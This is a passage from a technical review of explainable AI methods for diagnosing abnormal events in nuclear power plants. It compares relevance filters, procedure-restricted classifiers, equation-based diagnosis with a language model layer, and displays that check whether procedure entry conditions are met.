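| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system; exhaust hood of the low-pressure turbine | Condensate system; low-pressure feedwater heater; essential service water | Condensate system; low-pressure feedwater heater; circulating water system |

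In every case the filter removed one system and another took its place, and the replacements make physical sense. The circulating water system cools the condenser, so an engineer looking into a loss of vacuum would probably check it early. It replaced essential service water, which cools other equipment. The volume control tank holds water for the charging pumps, which also supply the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. The entry conditions for a tube leak include the pressurizer, and the unfiltered list had included no system from those conditions.

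However, the filter brought the explanations only slightly closer to the procedures. Before filtering, seven of the nine systems listed were absent from the entry conditions for their fault. Filtering reduced this to six of the nine, and the pressurizer accounts for the whole improvement.

The paper is inconsistent about the pressurizer in the second case. According to the text, the pressurizer was in the entry conditions and was a key cause both before and after filtering, but the table for that case doesn't list it in any column. The table lists the reactor coolant pump in all three, so the text probably names the wrong component. If the text were right, the filter would have kept a second component from the entry conditions. But the reactor coolant pump fits the fault much better, and the interface highlighted that system, with graphs of the temperature and flow of its seal water.

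The third case best supports keeping a measurement that is not in the procedure. Under the procedure, operators look for a rising temperature in the exhaust hood, where steam leaves the low-pressure turbine. The network relied on a rising temperature at the inlet of the low-pressure feedwater heater. Both temperatures rise when the condenser loses vacuum, because steam then condenses at a higher temperature and the water that goes on to the heater is warmer. An operator who knows the plant could work this out and would then have a second sign of the fault.

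### Physical connection and the procedure

The filter does not use the procedure. It can keep a feedwater heater in the explanation of a tube leak because water and heat connect the heater to the steam generator, even though the entry conditions do not mention it. Shin and colleagues accept this. They wanted operators to be able to understand an explanation even when it departs from the entry conditions, and they see such departures as a possible source of new insight. But an operator who has to justify entering an AOP cannot use the heater's temperature as an entry condition, however clear its connection to the leak is.

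Physical connection is also an easy condition to meet. Power plants circulate their water, and the flow model closes each mass flow into a circuit, so a disturbance could in principle travel far around the circuit. The model doesn't include the size or timing of effects. The same branch can therefore contain an effect that appears within seconds and one that is too weak to measure or would take an hour to appear, even though the network was trained on one-minute runs.

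The consequence tree shows whether each function should become high or low, but the filter's five steps check only whether a system lies on the branch. Suppose the tree for some fault leads to a low tank level, but the network based its diagnosis on a rising one. The filter would keep the tank in the explanation. Comparing the direction of each reading with the tree would reveal the contradiction and give the operator a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

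Adding up the scores creates another problem because it favours long branches. In an invented example, one branch has three systems with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which total 1.8. Another has six systems with scores of 0.35 each, which total 2.1. The filter chooses the second branch and discards the two systems most relevant to the diagnosis. If the screen lists only the three leading systems, as the paper's tables do, the operator sees three systems at 0.35 but not the other three, without which the branch would not have been chosen. Averaging the scores would instead favour short branches, since a single system at 0.9 would beat a pair at 0.9 and 0.8. Engineers could test several rules and see how often the chosen branch changes, but Shin and colleagues report results for only one.

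The first step has a similar bias. The feedwater heater drains and vents form a system with 48 measurements, while the residual heat removal system has three. A system with 48 scores has more chances to produce a high one, even if the scores are partly noise.

The filter's reliability depends heavily on the person who builds the flow model. Lind and Zhang describe the work as iterative and time-consuming for anyone but an expert. Their own model of a pressurized water reactor combines three coolant loops into one, because a failure in any of them means the whole cooling system has failed. It also leaves out the flow of water through the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, which is too small to matter in normal operation. Both simplifications suit the model's purpose, but a filter built on it could not trace a disturbance through the seal flow, where the second test case begins. Lind and Zhang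 say that their method finds every possible path only within the scope of the model, so if the modeller leaves out a real connection, the filter will treat good evidence as irrelevant.

### An earlier filter for chest X-rays

Shin and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine. *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (Yuan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is about networks that detect a pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. Explanations of these networks often highlight parts of the X-ray where a pneumothorax could not occur.

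Yuan and colleagues started with one radiologist's outline of an affected area. They mirrored it to cover both sides of the chest and widened it to allow for differences between X-rays. The result is a fixed template of the places where a pneumothorax is likely. They set the relevance of every pixel outside the template to zero and selected the highest-scoring pixels inside it.

They tested the template with three explanation methods, two networks and two collections of X-rays. They scored each explanation by comparing the highlighted area with the area that radiologists had outlined, using the Dice coefficient. This is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so it is 100% for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The template improved the score in all twelve combinations, by an average of 94%, but the scores remained low. They were between 1.9% and 5.9% before filtering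 and between 3.6% and 8.5% after. Yuan and colleagues point out that the Korean regulator requires at least 20% for clinically relevant explanations.

The improvement does not show that the filtered explanations describe the networks any better, because a filter can produce such a gain on its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that the affected area covers 2% of an X-ray and lies inside a template that covers 20%. A program highlights 5% of the pixels at random. On average, the overlap with the affected area is 0.1% of the image, and the Dice coefficient is 0.2 / (5 + 2), or about 3%. The template removes four fifths of the highlighted pixels and none of the overlap, so the coefficient more than doubles to 0.2 / (1 + 2), or about 7%.

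Agreement with a radiologist's outline measures how plausible an explanation is. Suppose a network had learned to recognise a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, because that hospital treats many patients with a pneumothorax. An unfiltered explanation would highlight the label, and a radiologist would see at once that something was wrong. The template would remove that highlight and leave some weaker ones along the edge of the lung.

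The template also fails when the air has collected somewhere unusual, and Yuan and colleagues give examples in which it deletes a correct highlight. The nuclear filter is more flexible because it has a separate tree for each fault, but it too works best on faults that behave as the modeller expected, and an operator probably needs less help with those.

### When the removed evidence matters

The nuclear filter could hide a problem, as the template hides the printed label, because it removes clues from the explanation without changing the network. Essential service water was among the leading systems for both the tube leak and the loss of condenser vacuum, two faults in different parts of the plant. Shin and colleagues call it outside the operators' scope of understanding for the tube leak and a possible distraction for the loss of vacuum, but say it may have been relevant to the network's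 diagnosis. If it was, the network used something that makes little physical sense for either fault. It may have learned a pattern that exists only in the simulator, which would be a reason to distrust it in a real plant.

It is also possible that the network hardly used essential service water and that LRP overstated its relevance. Removing it would then make the explanation more faithful. The published tests cannot settle this, because Shin and colleagues ran the deletion test on the relevance scores before filtering and do not report a faithfulness test of the explanation the operator sees. One such test would set all six essential service water measurements to their normal values and run the classifier again. If the diagnosis held with the same confidence, the filter would have removed little of importance. Engineers would also need to reset several systems together, since other measurements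 may carry the same information.

The systems that replace the filtered ones may also mislead the operator. The lists before filtering seem to show the three systems with the highest relevance scores. If so, the pressurizer scored lower than essential service water in the tube leak and entered the top three only when the filter removed a stronger influence. An operator who sees the pressurizer marked may assume that the network relied on the same symptom that the procedure checks. Weak influences get small markers, which gives some protection, but the operator cannot tell that a larger marker is missing.

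The filter is most dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong, because it always uses the tree of the diagnosed event. Suppose a fault occurs in the essential service water system, which is not among the 15 events the network can identify, and the network diagnoses a tube leak, mainly because of the service water readings. The unfiltered explanation would point towards the real fault. The filter would remove those readings, since they are not on any path from a tube leak, and show the systems that a tube leak could affect. The more clearly the relevance scores contradict the diagnosis, the more of them the filter removes. Those scores may be useful to engineers. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee pass relevance scores to a second classifier that predicts whether the diagnosis should be trusted.

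The operator could notice the error from the graphs. If the operator selected the pressurizer, its graph would show a steady level, whereas a leak should make the level fall. This check depends on the operator looking at the plant, so it would work equally well without the explanation.

### The case for filtering

Shin and colleagues have good reasons for not showing everything. An operator dealing with an abnormal event already has to read alarms and find a procedure. According to earlier research they cite, an explanation the operator does not understand can add to the confusion. In a study they also cite, users judged a model's performance better when its explanations included domain knowledge. A complete list of 391 relevance scores would be faithful to the method that produced it, but it would be useless in a control room. Any display has to leave some information out, and a rule based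 on plant physics is easier to defend than an arbitrary cut-off.

Whether the omissions mislead operators depends partly on how they interpret the display. The filtered display is a reasonable list of places to look for signs of a tube leak, since the pressurizer belongs on such a list and essential service water does not. But it is an incomplete account of how the network reached its answer. Shin and colleagues describe the highlighted systems both as expected causes that help operators reason for themselves and as the information from which the network inferred its result.

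The screen could keep most of the filter's benefit while showing what percentage of the total relevance was removed and letting the operator open the full list. Suppose the relevance scores are 1.0 for essential service water, 0.8 for the steam generator, 0.6 for the feedwater heater and 0.2 for the pressurizer. If the filter removes essential service water, it removes 1.0 out of 2.6, or 38% of the total. A high percentage would not prove the diagnosis wrong, since correct diagnoses can also rest on measurements outside the branch, but it would be a reason for the operator to check the entry conditions more carefully. Engineers could also record the unfiltered scores during testing and investigate any system that keeps appearing where it has no physical role.

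Nobody yet knows whether operators do better with the filter. Shin and colleagues call for a usability evaluation, noting that the display adds to the information operators must already absorb for their existing tasks, and that someone has to work out how much of it they can use. The evaluation would have to compare the filtered display with the unfiltered one, and include wrong diagnoses and faults missing from the network's list. If it included only correct diagnoses, an operator who accepted every answer would get a perfect result, and a display that made every answer look convincing would seem successful.

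Cho and Lee's 2026 interface, from the same laboratory, also colours each system on a plant diagram by its contribution to the diagnosis. They do not describe a flow filter, and they too leave testing with operators to future work.

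## Building the classifier around the procedures

Besides filtering the explanation of a finished network, engineers can restrict the network's inputs to measurements in the procedure, so that its explanation cannot name any others. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Study on Application of Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argued for designing explanations around the operator. They thought explanations of neural networks had so far mostly helped developers. They proposed judging an explanation by whether people can understand it and by how users rate its clarity and usefulness.

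A year later the group, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and Chosun University, had a working design. In *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2023) define an operator-centred explanation as one that is interpretable, meaning it gives the reasons for the network's decision, and comprehensible, meaning it fits the operator's mental model. They therefore say the explanation should consist of variables from the procedure, because operators normally work by checking those.

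### Twelve small networks and one that decides

Koo and colleagues used the institute's compact nuclear simulator to produce 382 runs of twelve abnormal events, each run starting in normal operation. They went through the twelve corresponding AOPs and kept the 41 variables the simulator could supply. The design therefore omits any symptom the simulator does not model, even if the procedure lists it.

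Koo and colleagues trained twelve networks, called sub-models, and gave each one only the variables of a single AOP. Each sub-model still has to distinguish all thirteen plant states (the twelve events and normal operation), including events that may barely affect its variables. Another trained model, the meta-model, takes the outputs of the twelve sub-models and makes the final diagnosis. Engineers call this arrangement stacking. If each sub-model passes on one score per state, the meta-model receives 156 numbers and no direct plant readings. Koo and colleagues chose this design because they expected a single network to be less accurate if it had only one procedure's variables, and to give less useful explanations if it had all of them.

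The sub-models are convolutional networks whose filters slide along the time axis. They use only current and past readings, and skip some so that a small filter can cover a longer period. After the meta-model outputs an event label, a program applies Grad-CAM to the sub-model for that event and colours each of that sub-model's variables to show its importance over time.

For comparison, Koo and colleagues trained one ordinary network of the same structure on all 41 variables. They show the ordinary network's explanation and the sub-model's explanation for a single run of an event labeled ab60-02. *Abnormal Diagnosis using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) lists this event as a rupture at the front end of the regenerative heat exchanger, where water leaving the reactor circuit warms the water going back in. The ordinary network's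 explanation highlighted two variables, WHV22 and WFWLN1, that are not in the procedure for ab60-02. The sub-model's explanation could not include them because they are not among its inputs.

Both variables must come from one of the other eleven procedures, since the ordinary network had no other inputs. Koo and colleagues do not explain the labels, but WFWLN1 looks like a feedwater flow. A normal feedwater flow would be good evidence against a feedwater fault, and the network may have used it that way. If so, the two variables helped rule out other events, and an operator weighing several procedures might have wanted to know about them.

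### What the accuracy figures compare

The stacked design reached an accuracy of 0.944 and the ordinary network 0.942, and Koo and colleagues conclude that their explanations did not reduce accuracy. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is negligible. It is smaller than one run out of the 382 (0.26%), so the accuracy presumably counts stretches of data shorter than a run.

In the comparison, dividing the 41 variables among twelve networks did no visible harm. Both designs excluded every measurement that appears in no procedure, so the comparison can't show how much harm that exclusion did. To find out, the group would have to train another network on everything the simulator records.

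Excluding measurements could lower accuracy considerably. An accuracy of 0.944 means about one wrong answer in eighteen, while the networks that Shin and colleagues trained on 391 measurements made almost no mistakes on sixteen plant states. The two studies used different simulators and faults, and some of the errors in the 2023 study may fall in the first seconds after a fault, when the plant still looks normal. But some of the difference may also come from excluding useful measurements.

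Koo and colleagues base their claim that the stacked design gives better explanations on how they built it. Each sub-model uses only variables from the procedure, so even a program that ranked them at random would name only those variables. The group did not ask operators to rate the explanations, although it had proposed user satisfaction as one of its criteria in 2022. It selects variables "described" in an AOP, which may include some that operators adjust later in the procedure and do not use to recognise the event.

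### Reasons from one network, a decision from another

In the stacked design, the explanation describes one of the twelve sub-models, while the diagnosis comes from the meta-model, which uses all of them, so the explanation can leave something out. Suppose the procedure for event A lists a falling tank level, and the procedure for event B lists a falling tank level and a rising temperature. Event A occurs, so the level falls and the temperature stays normal.

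| | Score for event A | Score for event B |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-model for A (receives the level) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sub-model for B (receives the level and the temperature) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The meta-model correctly diagnoses A. The display then shows the explanation from the sub-model for A, which can include only the level, but the level fits both events equally well. The normal temperature distinguished A from the other event, and the operator does not see it in the explanation.

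The design allows the meta-model to diagnose event A even when the sub-model for A gives its highest score to event B. The operator would then see an explanation from a sub-model whose output does not match the diagnosis. Koo and colleagues do not report how often this happens, though it would be easy to count. The display could also warn the operator whenever the two models give different results.

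If the meta-model is also a neural network, engineers could calculate an explanation of the whole design. Let z be the meta-model's score for the diagnosed event and, to keep the notation short, let pₘ be a single output of sub-model m. By the chain rule, the effect of a reading x on the score is

∂z/∂x = Σₘ (∂z/∂pₘ)(∂pₘ/∂x)

where the sum runs over all twelve sub-models. The display covers only the sub-model of the diagnosed event. Including the other eleven would make the explanation more faithful, but it would bring back variables from other procedures, possibly including WHV22 and WFWLN1. One compromise would be to show them separately, as evidence against particular rival events.

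The design would also be laborious to maintain. A plant with 82 AOPs would need 82 sub-models, and engineers would have to retrain all of them for each new event, because every sub-model chooses from the full list. If the plant revised a procedure by adding or removing a variable, they would have to retrain that procedure's sub-model and the meta-model, then test the whole design again.

### Diagnosis from physical equations

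Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has taken a different approach with PRO-AID, a diagnostic program dating from the 1990s. PRO-AID uses equations for the plant's normal behavior and looks for readings that violate them. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) added a large language model that puts the diagnosis into words and answers questions about it.

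Each equation links several sensors. The difference between its two sides is called a residual, and it should be zero, apart from noise, as long as the sensors and the equipment work. Dave and colleagues tested the program on a loop that purifies liquid sodium at Argonne. Hot sodium flows through a heat exchanger on its way to a filter, and warms the cooler sodium coming back. If the same amount flows on both sides and no heat escapes, the hot side must cool by as much as the cold side warms:

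r = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet)

In a made-up example, the hot side cools from 300 to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 to 250 °C, so the residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the hot outlet thermometer reads 10 degrees too high, the residual becomes 90 − 100 = −10. This shows that something is wrong, but the residual would also be −10 if the cold outlet thermometer read 10 degrees too high.

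PRO-AID therefore compares several residuals. It can calculate what a sensor ought to read from the other sensors and the equations, and use this "virtual sensor" in place of the real one. In the test, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the reading of TC 117, the thermometer at the hot outlet. About a minute later, five of the residuals had moved away from zero, all of which depended on TC 117. Three of them were versions of one heat-transfer equation in which a virtual sensor replaced one of the other three thermometers. The version that stayed at zero was presumably the one that replaced TC 117. Only one of the nine candidate faults matched this pattern, and PRO-AID diagnosed it correctly.

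An operator can follow this reasoning with four temperatures and some subtraction, which is close to the kind of check that a written procedure allows. Because the program derived its answer from the residuals, the explanation is also faithful, which a relevance score cannot guarantee.

The language model brings back some of the uncertainty. Dave and colleagues used GPT-4 and tried to prevent false statements by placing another program between it and the plant. This program stores which residuals depend on which sensors and faults, and supplies GPT-4 with the relevant information for each question. GPT-4's explanation of why PRO-AID had rejected the other faults was correct, since those faults would have produced different patterns of residuals. Its account of TC 119, a thermometer that was working properly, was less convincing. The answer described the readings as becoming less consistent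 before calling the sensor normal, and an operator could easily have taken the first part as a warning. The paper covers one injected fault and a few sample answers, and does not measure how often the wording matches the diagnosis.

### What operators wanted to see

PRO-AID does not use the procedures to reach a diagnosis. Its lead developer, Richard Vilim, calls it "an engine that reasons just like an operator would reason" in Menser (2024), *Staying Ahead of the Curve*. Before the language model was added, operators tried PRO-AID in a display that Idaho National Laboratory built for a full-scale control room simulator.

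*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes a session in which one crew of three licensed operators faced a simulated small leak in the letdown line. PRO-AID detected the leak within 18 seconds, while the first plant alarm would have taken 26 minutes. From the available sensors, the program could not tell whether the line was broken or blocked, and it could narrow the location only to a section of the line. The display highlighted the components that might be at fault and recommended the loss-of-letdown procedure.

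The operators found the early warning useful, but suggested that the highlighted components might draw them to the wrong information. Although the explanation was physically sound, they wanted the display to direct them first to the reduced letdown flow, the reading they considered most important. Ulrich and colleagues agreed and wrote that choosing the most relevant reading for each fault would take further analysis.

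The 26 minutes also make it harder to tie a diagnosis to a procedure. For most of that time, the diagnosis would be broadly right, but any entry condition that depended on an alarm would still be unmet. A program that waited for the procedure's conditions would lose most of its lead time.

Unlike a freely trained classifier, PRO-AID cannot use a pattern for which it has no equation. A network trained on many leaks and blockages, for example, might learn to distinguish the two by a subtle difference in timing. PRO-AID also needs enough sensors to make its equations useful. But engineers do not have to give it a list of candidate faults or simulate hundreds of examples of each.

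Argonne National Laboratory has since extended the program, according to an undated description on its website. PRO-AID now ranks possible faults by probability and stops using sensors it finds have failed. A second AI model reads the plant's piping diagrams and writes the description from which PRO-AID assembles its equations. This saves a lot of work, but if the model misreads a valve or pipe, the equations could be wrong. The laboratory mentions tests with data from two American utilities but doesn't give results.

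Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025), in *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, automate the same step. One language model builds a model of a system's functions from its documentation, and a second answers questions by running diagnostic tools on that functional model. For an auxiliary feedwater system, they report an accuracy of over 90% on key elements. Somebody would still have to find and correct the remaining errors before a control room could rely on the functional model.

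### A language model that follows a guideline

A language model can also work through a written guideline directly. *G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in this way to analyse reports of human error at Chinese nuclear plants. Analysing reports after an event is a different task from diagnosing a live plant, but the design follows a written procedure much more closely than the other designs do.

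The program presents the guideline's nine steps to the language model as questions, such as whether the person acted intentionally, whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct. The model first extracts the relevant facts from the report, then answers each question and gives a short reason. Fixed rules turn the answers into one of seven causes. For example, an intentional act by someone aware of the consequences counts as deliberate sabotage, and departing from a correct procedure counts as a violation. A final stage checks the answers and the result against the rules and repairs any contradiction.

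The answers therefore determine the result, whereas the explanation in the stacked design covers only one of its networks. But a language model writes the short reasons, and they may not reflect how it arrived at an answer. The repair stage can also change an answer to fit the rules, and a reader may then mistake the changed answer for part of the original reasoning.

Xiao and colleagues collected 266 reports, and an expert labeled 30 of them for testing. Violations made up 23 of the 30, so a program that classified every report as a violation would get 23 right.

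| Method | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Always answering "violation" | 23 |
| Logistic regression on the words of the report | 23 |
| Language model answering in one step | 17 |
| First version of the questions, without repair | 1 |
| First version of the questions, with repair | 15 |
| Improved questions, without repair | 25 |
| Improved questions, with repair | 25 |

The full design did significantly better than the same language model answering in one step. It classified two more reports correctly than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.617). When Xiao and colleagues ran the full design on all 266 reports, it labeled 262 of them violations. That may be roughly right for this collection, but labeling nearly every report a violation makes it hard to tell how much the program gains from following the guideline.

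With the first version of the questions, 26 of the 30 results contradicted the rules before repair. Repair removed every contradiction, but half of the results were still wrong. An analysis can be consistent with a guideline and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the rules check only whether the answers fit together. Even with the improved questions, the language model's answers to the individual steps matched the expert's only about 81% of the time on average.

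The expert did not always follow the guideline either. In four of the 30 reports, the expert's answers to the steps did not lead to the cause the expert had chosen. Xiao and colleagues revised those answers to match the chosen cause. This made the test data consistent, but it also removed the cases in which the expert and the guideline had disagreed.

Unlike a freely trained classifier, G-SHARE cannot use any clue that the nine questions do not cover, and it depends on the language model to answer them correctly. Three of the 30 reports involved a management deficiency, such as a defective procedure, and G-SHARE missed all three. In two of them, it did not detect that the procedure was defective and attributed the event to a violation by the operator.

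## Showing whether the procedure's entry conditions are met

Engineers can also leave the classifier and its explanation unchanged and check the procedure's entry conditions separately. A short program compares the plant's readings with the entry conditions for the diagnosed event, and the screen shows the result next to the diagnosis. If a condition is not met, the operator gets a discrepancy report, which shows where the diagnosis and the procedure disagree. The classifier can then use any measurement that helps it distinguish between events, while the operator still sees the signs named in the procedure.

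Comparing the diagnosis to the entry conditions means checking whether the conditions for, say, a tube leak hold in the plant right now. This is easy to confuse with comparing the explanation to the entry conditions, which means checking whether those conditions mention the measurements with the highest relevance scores.

Comparing the explanation with the entry conditions can give a different result from checking whether those conditions are met. In the tube leak that Shin and colleagues simulated, the unfiltered explanation included no system from the entry conditions, but the pressurizer level may well have been falling as the procedure describes. Conversely, suppose a procedure lists a low pressurizer level, and a network bases its diagnosis mostly on that level while it is normal. The explanation then includes the right gauge, but the condition is not met. An operator deciding whether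 to enter an AOP needs to know whether the conditions are met. Whether the explanation includes the same gauges matters more to someone judging how the network works.

### Six steps and four panels

Park and colleagues at Chosun University presented a design of this kind in 2020. They simulated 20 abnormal events and trained the system on normal operation and 15 of the events, keeping the other five to test its response to unfamiliar faults. The system works in six steps:

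1. Check whether the plant's behaviour resembles anything in the training data. If it does not, stop and call the operator.
2. Check whether the plant is in an abnormal state.
3. Diagnose the event with a classifier.
4. Check the diagnosis with a separate network for that event.
5. Check the event's expected symptoms with IF-THEN rules.
6. Calculate with SHAP how much each measurement contributed to the diagnosis.

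Steps 1, 2 and 4 use autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then try to reproduce it. An autoencoder reproduces data well only if the data resemble its training runs. If x is the input and x′ the reproduction, the error is

L = ‖x − x′‖²

and the system raises a warning when L exceeds the average error in training plus three standard deviations. If training errors average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, the limit is 0.05. Park and colleagues tried step 4 on a run in which the pressurizer's relief valve had opened. The error stayed below the limit in the autoencoder for that event. It exceeded the limit in the autoencoder for an open safety valve, although the two events have similar symptoms.

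The classifier in step 3 combines many small decision trees, each of which sorts the data by comparing readings with a series of thresholds. According to the slides by Park and colleagues, its inputs were 137 of the simulator's 2,222 variables, selected for their importance to the classification. The autoencoders received 46 variables taken from the expected symptoms. The classifier could therefore base a diagnosis on measurements that are not on any list of symptoms.

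The results appear in four panels. The panel for steps 1 to 5 includes a list of the diagnosed event's symptoms, and another plots the readings behind them. The other two cover the explanation, one with the main contributions and the other with a table describing each variable. In the relief valve example, 173 seconds into the run, the classifier had the right diagnosis and four of the five symptoms were present. The explanation had one main contribution, the state of the relief valve, and no other contribution was above 1%. A button labeled "Why not something else?" opens the evidence against other events. In this case, the evidence showed that the classifier had rejected an open safety valve because that valve was closed.

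An operator would easily accept this explanation, but a diagnosis that depends on one valve signal can fail if that signal is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the indicator showed the stuck-open valve as closed. A classifier receiving that signal might well have diagnosed the wrong event, and the panel would then have listed that event's symptoms.

The colours could also cause confusion. A red line in the symptom list means a symptom is present, which supports the diagnosis, but a red line for step 4 means the diagnosis has failed its check. When everything agrees, the check is green and the symptoms are red.

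This design shows how the diagnosis compares with the expected symptoms, but the operator has to compare the explanation with those symptoms by looking between panels and recognising which variables appear in both.

### An open relief valve in four combinations

Before designing the panels, Park and colleagues used the rules to calculate what percentage of each event's symptoms was present. In what appears to be a run with an open relief valve, the figure was 100% for both the open relief valve and a leak from the chemical and volume control system into the component cooling water, and 80% for an open safety valve. The classifier correctly diagnosed the open relief valve, but imagining that it had chosen one of the other events gives all four combinations of a right or wrong diagnosis with met or unmet conditions.

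| | All symptoms present | Some symptoms absent |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | Relief valve, 100% | Relief valve, 4 of 5 (at 173 seconds) |
| Diagnosis wrong | Leak into the cooling water, 100% | Safety valve, 80% |

If the classifier diagnoses a relief valve fault and all the symptoms of that fault are present, the operator has good grounds for entering the procedure. The symptoms do not prove the diagnosis, though, because they fit the leak equally well.

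The diagnosis is still right with four of the five symptoms present, but an operator who insisted on all five would reject it. The missing symptom might appear later, or only when the valve opens wider. The engineer who turned the procedure into rules might also have set a threshold too strictly. Procedures often describe a symptom in words such as "pressure decreasing", but a program needs numbers for how fast the pressure must fall and for how long.

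A wrong diagnosis of the leak is most dangerous when all the leak's symptoms are present, because the display then gives no warning. Both events take coolant out of the reactor circuit, which may be why they share symptoms. In a real plant, a leak of reactor coolant would probably also raise the radioactivity of the cooling water, and a rule for that symptom might have separated the two events. How useful the check is therefore depends on whether the rules include the symptoms that distinguish one procedure from another.

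If the classifier wrongly diagnoses the safety valve, the operator sees that a symptom is missing. But four out of five symptoms is 80%, the same figure as for the correct diagnosis at 173 seconds, so the operator has to find out which symptom is absent. If it is an open safety valve, and a reliable sensor shows the valve closed, the diagnosis is almost certainly wrong. If it is an alarm that usually takes several minutes to appear, its absence is only weak evidence against the diagnosis.

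Park and colleagues noted some of these problems: events have different numbers of symptoms, similar events share symptoms, and a percentage does not show which symptoms are present. The panel therefore lists the symptoms individually, but only for the diagnosed event. Another event fitted perfectly under the rules, and the operator would not learn this from the panel.

The tie is also a good reason to keep the classifier. It used the valve's position to distinguish between the relief valve and the leak, which the rules alone could not do.

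### A consistency check without entry conditions

The consistency check that Kim and colleagues published in 2022 tests whether the classifier's own probabilities remain steady. It sounds similar to checking the procedure's entry conditions, but it does not compare the plant with the procedure.

In their two-network design, a wrong choice of AOP by the first network often makes the second network's probabilities unstable, because none of its sub-procedures is right. In one run, a tube leak that the first network had taken for a charging water fault, several sub-procedures became the most probable in turn. The check looks for three signs of this over the one-minute run:

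- The average probability after 30 seconds is below 0.5.
- The probability falls by more than 0.1 between the middle and the end of the minute.
- The lowest probability is 0.1 or less.

When a result fails the consistency check, the program rules out the chosen AOP, takes the next most probable one and picks a sub-procedure within it. Then it runs the check again.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,978 simulated runs covering 19 AOPs. They used two types of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). Both process readings in time order and carry information forward from earlier readings.

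| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses before the check | 33 | 16 |
| Wrong diagnoses found inconsistent | 7 | 13 |
| Corrected by the second attempt | 6 | 13 |
| Accuracy before | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy after | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The check raised no false alarms in either test. With the LSTM it caught most of the errors, but with the GRU it passed 26 of the 33 wrong diagnoses as consistent. Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying twelve combinations and do not describe using a separate set of runs for this, so the results on new data could be worse.

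One weakness is that a network for an AOP with a single sub-procedure must give that sub-procedure a probability of 1, so the result looks consistent even when the AOP is wrong. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by grouping several such AOPs under one network, which then had sub-procedures to choose between.

A classifier's probability can stay steady even when its diagnosis is wrong. In the invented example with events A, B and C, the classifier mistook the unlisted event C for event A with a probability of 0.94. If the readings stayed the same for a minute, so would the probability, and the diagnosis would pass a test for steadiness. The level gauge would show at once that the entry condition for event A was false. However, Kim and colleagues' check needs no rules for each procedure, and it might catch a wrong diagnosis whose entry conditions happen to hold. The two checks could be useful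 together, as long as the screen does not use the word "consistent" for both.

### Comparing several procedures

*A reliable intelligent diagnostic assistant for nuclear power plants* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2022) develops the Chosun University design further, replacing the LSTM with GRUs. The method then became part of a larger system called AIDAA, and *Development of Operator Support System for the Abnormal Situations in NPPs* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype of that system.

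AIDAA lists several candidate procedures and shows, for each one, the classifier's confidence, the number of entry conditions that hold, and whether the procedure calls for urgent action. The SHAP contributions appear in a pop-up window. In the relief valve example, an operator could see from such a list that the procedure for the leak fitted equally well, provided the list included it. Like the percentage, however, the count does not show which conditions hold. The operator can find the alarms and symptoms on another display, which presents the chosen procedure step by step.

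Choi and colleagues also planned for events that no procedure covers. They drew on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished two ways of finding a fault. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the plant's symptoms with known patterns, such as those in an AOP. In a topographic search, the operator works through the layout of the plant to narrow down where the fault is. AIDAA supports topographic search by listing the systems most likely to be at fault, with the number of alarms in each, so an operator who finds that no candidate procedure fits can start looking for the faulty system.

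Cho and Lee used another of Rasmussen's ideas, the decision ladder, for the interface they presented in July 2026. The ladder sets out the steps between noticing that something is wrong and acting on it. Cho and Lee went through the steps that come before planning a response and worked out what an operator needs to know at each. They ended up with seven kinds of information:

- an alert that something is abnormal
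- the most likely diagnosis
- other candidate diagnoses, with the classifier's confidence in each
- the systems and variables that contributed to the diagnosis
- the predicted time until the reactor trips
- whether the entry conditions hold
- whether the sensors are working

They wanted the main diagnosis and the entry conditions to be visible at all times, and put the other candidates one click away. The example in the Cho and Lee slides is a rising water level in the condenser hotwell, where condensed steam collects. The plant diagram marks high contributions in red, medium ones in orange and low ones in yellow. A separate table lists each entry condition as true or false. Selecting a condition shows the current reading, the setpoint and a graph. If the operator selects another candidate diagnosis, the whole display changes to that candidate, so the operator can examine the conditions of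 rival procedures in turn.

The table of conditions shows disagreements more precisely than AIDAA's count does, but it does not compare the conditions with the explanation. An operator can select a coloured system to see its main variables, then select an entry condition to see the variables behind it. Both lists appear in the same panel, apparently one at a time, so the operator would have to remember one while reading the other.

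| Design | Diagnosis and entry conditions | Explanation and entry conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2020 | Shows each symptom of the diagnosed event as present or absent | Left to the operator |
| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | No comparison | No explanation shown |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | Counts the conditions met for each candidate | Left to the operator |
| Cho and Lee, 2026 | Shows each condition as true or false | Left to the operator |

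A program could easily make the missing comparison. For the tube leak, using the systems that remained after Shin and colleagues applied their filter, it would produce three short lists:

- In both the explanation and the entry conditions: the pressurizer.
- In the explanation only: the steam generator and the low-pressure feedwater heater.
- In the entry conditions only: the reactor coolant system, the volume control tank and the charging system.

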